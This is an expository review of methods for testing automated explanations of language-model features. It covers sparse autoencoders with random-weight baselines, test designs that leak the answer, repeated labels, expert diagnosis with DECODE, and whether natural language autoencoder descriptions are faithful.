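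Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In some copies, they matched the mean and spread of the random weights to those of the trained weights. They then had a language model explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped. They were further apart in the smallest model. Scores were near chance only in a separate control, where the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each word.

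The difference between the random networks and the noise control suggests that the scores depended on each word having a consistent representation. Even in a random network, the word "road" starts out as the same list of numbers every time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on "road", and the explanation "the word 'road'" will be correct. The noise control gives "road" different numbers each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find.

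The features fit this account. In random networks, features at every depth tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

The best defence of the explanations is that random weights can preserve structure in language. A random network may therefore contain real, simple features, in which case the scores correctly indicate that the explanations match them. The random network is needed as a null comparison only for claims that the features come from training.

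### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. An autoencoder's *encoder* determines when each feature fires, and its *decoder* gives each feature a direction in activation space. The paper compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one of these parts stayed at, or near, its random starting values.

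Explanations for one partly random version of the autoencoder had an average detection accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The small gap is less damning than it seems because that version was not very random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still let training supply up to 36% of its squared length. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires and therefore what its explanation describes, also trained freely. With the encoder frozen at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The test was also fairly easy, since its negative examples were random excerpts rather than near misses.

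A second experiment raises a more serious doubt about the features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. It tested four kinds of autoencoder, each set to the correct number of features and level of activity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

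Many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show which set the network uses. An explanation may therefore accurately describe a feature that the network doesn't have. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders in general.

### Tests that give away the answer

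In Chen's study, the rule that didn't use the explanations beat the language models because of how a program builds the test excerpts for fuzzing. For one set of GPT-2 Small features, Neuronpedia stores excerpts of 17 tokens. The program cuts each activating excerpt around its strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91% of cases. It then marks the tokens with strong activations, so the middle token is nearly always marked. In non-activating excerpts, the program uses a fixed random procedure that almost never marks the middle token.

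Across 500 features, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the explanations.

The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the program's current code and infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were actually at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer reliably outscore the models. But a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it scores 0.969 because non-activating excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9.

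The simulation test on GPT-2 XL has a similar flaw. In its files, the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts, and none elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

If a score can be this high regardless of the explanation, a high score alone is not evidence for the explanation. The models did not necessarily use such shortcuts, though. GPT-4's input did not include the order of the texts. In the few fuzzing excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, the scorers usually gave the right one. It isn't clear whether they used the number of marks.

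#### Tests without the clue

Chen then built a fairer simulation test from 64-token excerpts of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in an excerpt. The two scorers were Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Prediction method | Average correlation over 49 features |
|---|---|
| Jev, with the real explanation | 0.331 |
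| Jev, with another feature's explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with another feature's explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen using the real activations | 0.171 |

The scores nearly vanish when the explanations are shuffled, so both models use them. Jev clearly beats every rule based on position, while Llama isn't reliably better than the last of these rules. However, a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. The test can't show how much of the shortfall is due to the explanations and how much to the scorer.

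Jev's average on the stored excerpts was 0.478, but those excerpts were also shorter and more of them activated the feature, so the clue may not explain the whole difference. Features that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other (rank correlation 0.73), so published comparisons between features may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

### One explanation for many features

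An explanation can pass a fair test and still be too general to distinguish its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from two language models and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns".

Two features that fire on different inputs can't both match "plural nouns" exactly. The annotators' notes suggest that many of these features do differ, since some supposedly fire in algebra, some in scientific writing, and some when the noun is the object of a preposition. A narrower label would fit such a feature better than "plural nouns". In learning theory, the two labels are competing hypotheses, and a test against random text may not rule out the broader one.

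People, not language models, wrote these labels. Many of the features concerned the same area of grammar, so labels were more likely to repeat than in a random sample. McCann expects language models to do worse but didn't test this. Models often write longer explanations than these labels, which averaged three words, so exact repeats might be rarer even if the meanings overlap as much.

McCann proposes a remedy, also untested, that compares each feature with the features most similar to it. The scorer gets one text that activates only the feature in question and a near miss that activates only a similar feature. It then uses the explanation to decide which is which. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise count a feature's description as strongly supported only if it holds up when tested on hard negative examples and distinguishes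 the feature from similar ones.

### Bad explanations and bad features

An explanation may be poor because the language model described the feature badly or because the feature has no consistent meaning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people tell these cases apart. Three experts used it to classify 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they could see 20 excerpts that activated it, explanations by three language models, and several scores for each explanation. A program learned from their decisions and classified the features they hadn't inspected.

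| Diagnosis | Share of features, range over the three experts |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in what activates the feature | 43–46% |
| The explanations miss a pattern in spelling or context | 5–9% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

If these figures are roughly right, better explainers would fix only a small share of the failures, because most of the badly explained features have no clear concept to find. But each expert inspected only about 100 features, and the program then classified the rest. On a set of 233 features, the experts' decisions matched a more careful classification moderately well (an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories), while the program's matched it poorly (0.23 to 0.29). Those 233 features were harder than average. The careful classification also isn't an independent standard, because one of the researchers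 made it with help from a language model.

All three experts nevertheless found that incoherent features were the main problem. A rule based only on automatic scores classified 58% of these features as well explained. But the rule was lenient, accepting average scores as low as 0.35, when random guessing gets 0.5.

Examining features separately can leave errors in their explanations unnoticed, as one pair of features shows. The first fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second fired on "state". Each explanation looked right on its own, but an expert who compared the two found that the first feature seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state". Random negative examples would rarely include "state", which is a near miss for the first feature.

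### Rebuilding a network's state from prose

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, do without excerpts and scorers. Instead of explaining what one unit responds to across many inputs, they describe the whole list of activations in one layer at one point in a text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how they work:

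1. A modified copy of the language model, the *verbalizer*, receives the list of activations and writes a short description in English.
2. A second modified copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt list h′ close to the original h.

The usual measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

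where h̄ is the average list. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering h̄ scores 0. For three Claude models, the result was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this measure rewards descriptions that identify the activations, even if the descriptions are false. If the verbalizer wrote "piano" whenever the network was processing a crosswalk, and the reconstructor learned this convention, the score could be perfect. Anthropic discourages such codes by first training the verbalizer on summaries of the preceding text and then penalising it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it doesn't check whether each statement is true.

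In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the concern on a publicly released pair of models, one that describes activations in Qwen2.5-7B and a reconstructor that turns descriptions back into activations. Denamganaï ran each candidate description through the reconstructor and selected the one that produced activations closer to the real ones.

The original description won all 320 comparisons when the rival described a different conversation. Denamganaï then had a language model write rivals that changed a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won 60.2% of the comparisons against these rivals, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Rivals with two or four false claims were about as hard to reject.

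Making one claim in a description false increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using a description of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. The score therefore depends on the general subject and wording but hardly at all on whether a particular claim is true. Training includes no negative examples that would push the description to rule out false alternatives.

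The experiment covers one released pair and, for the single-claim test, 35 conversations. Its result also depends on the original descriptions being true. If an original claim was already false, even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer it to the false replacement, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the claims are about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. The experiment didn't test claims about what a model plans or believes, which are harder to check.

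Interventions can provide some of the missing evidence. In one of Anthropic's case studies, a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word in the description to "mouse", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection between the altered state and the output. But they point out that adding the difference may work much like adding an instruction to the prompt, so a successful edit doesn't establish that the original state was correctly described as a plan or a belief.
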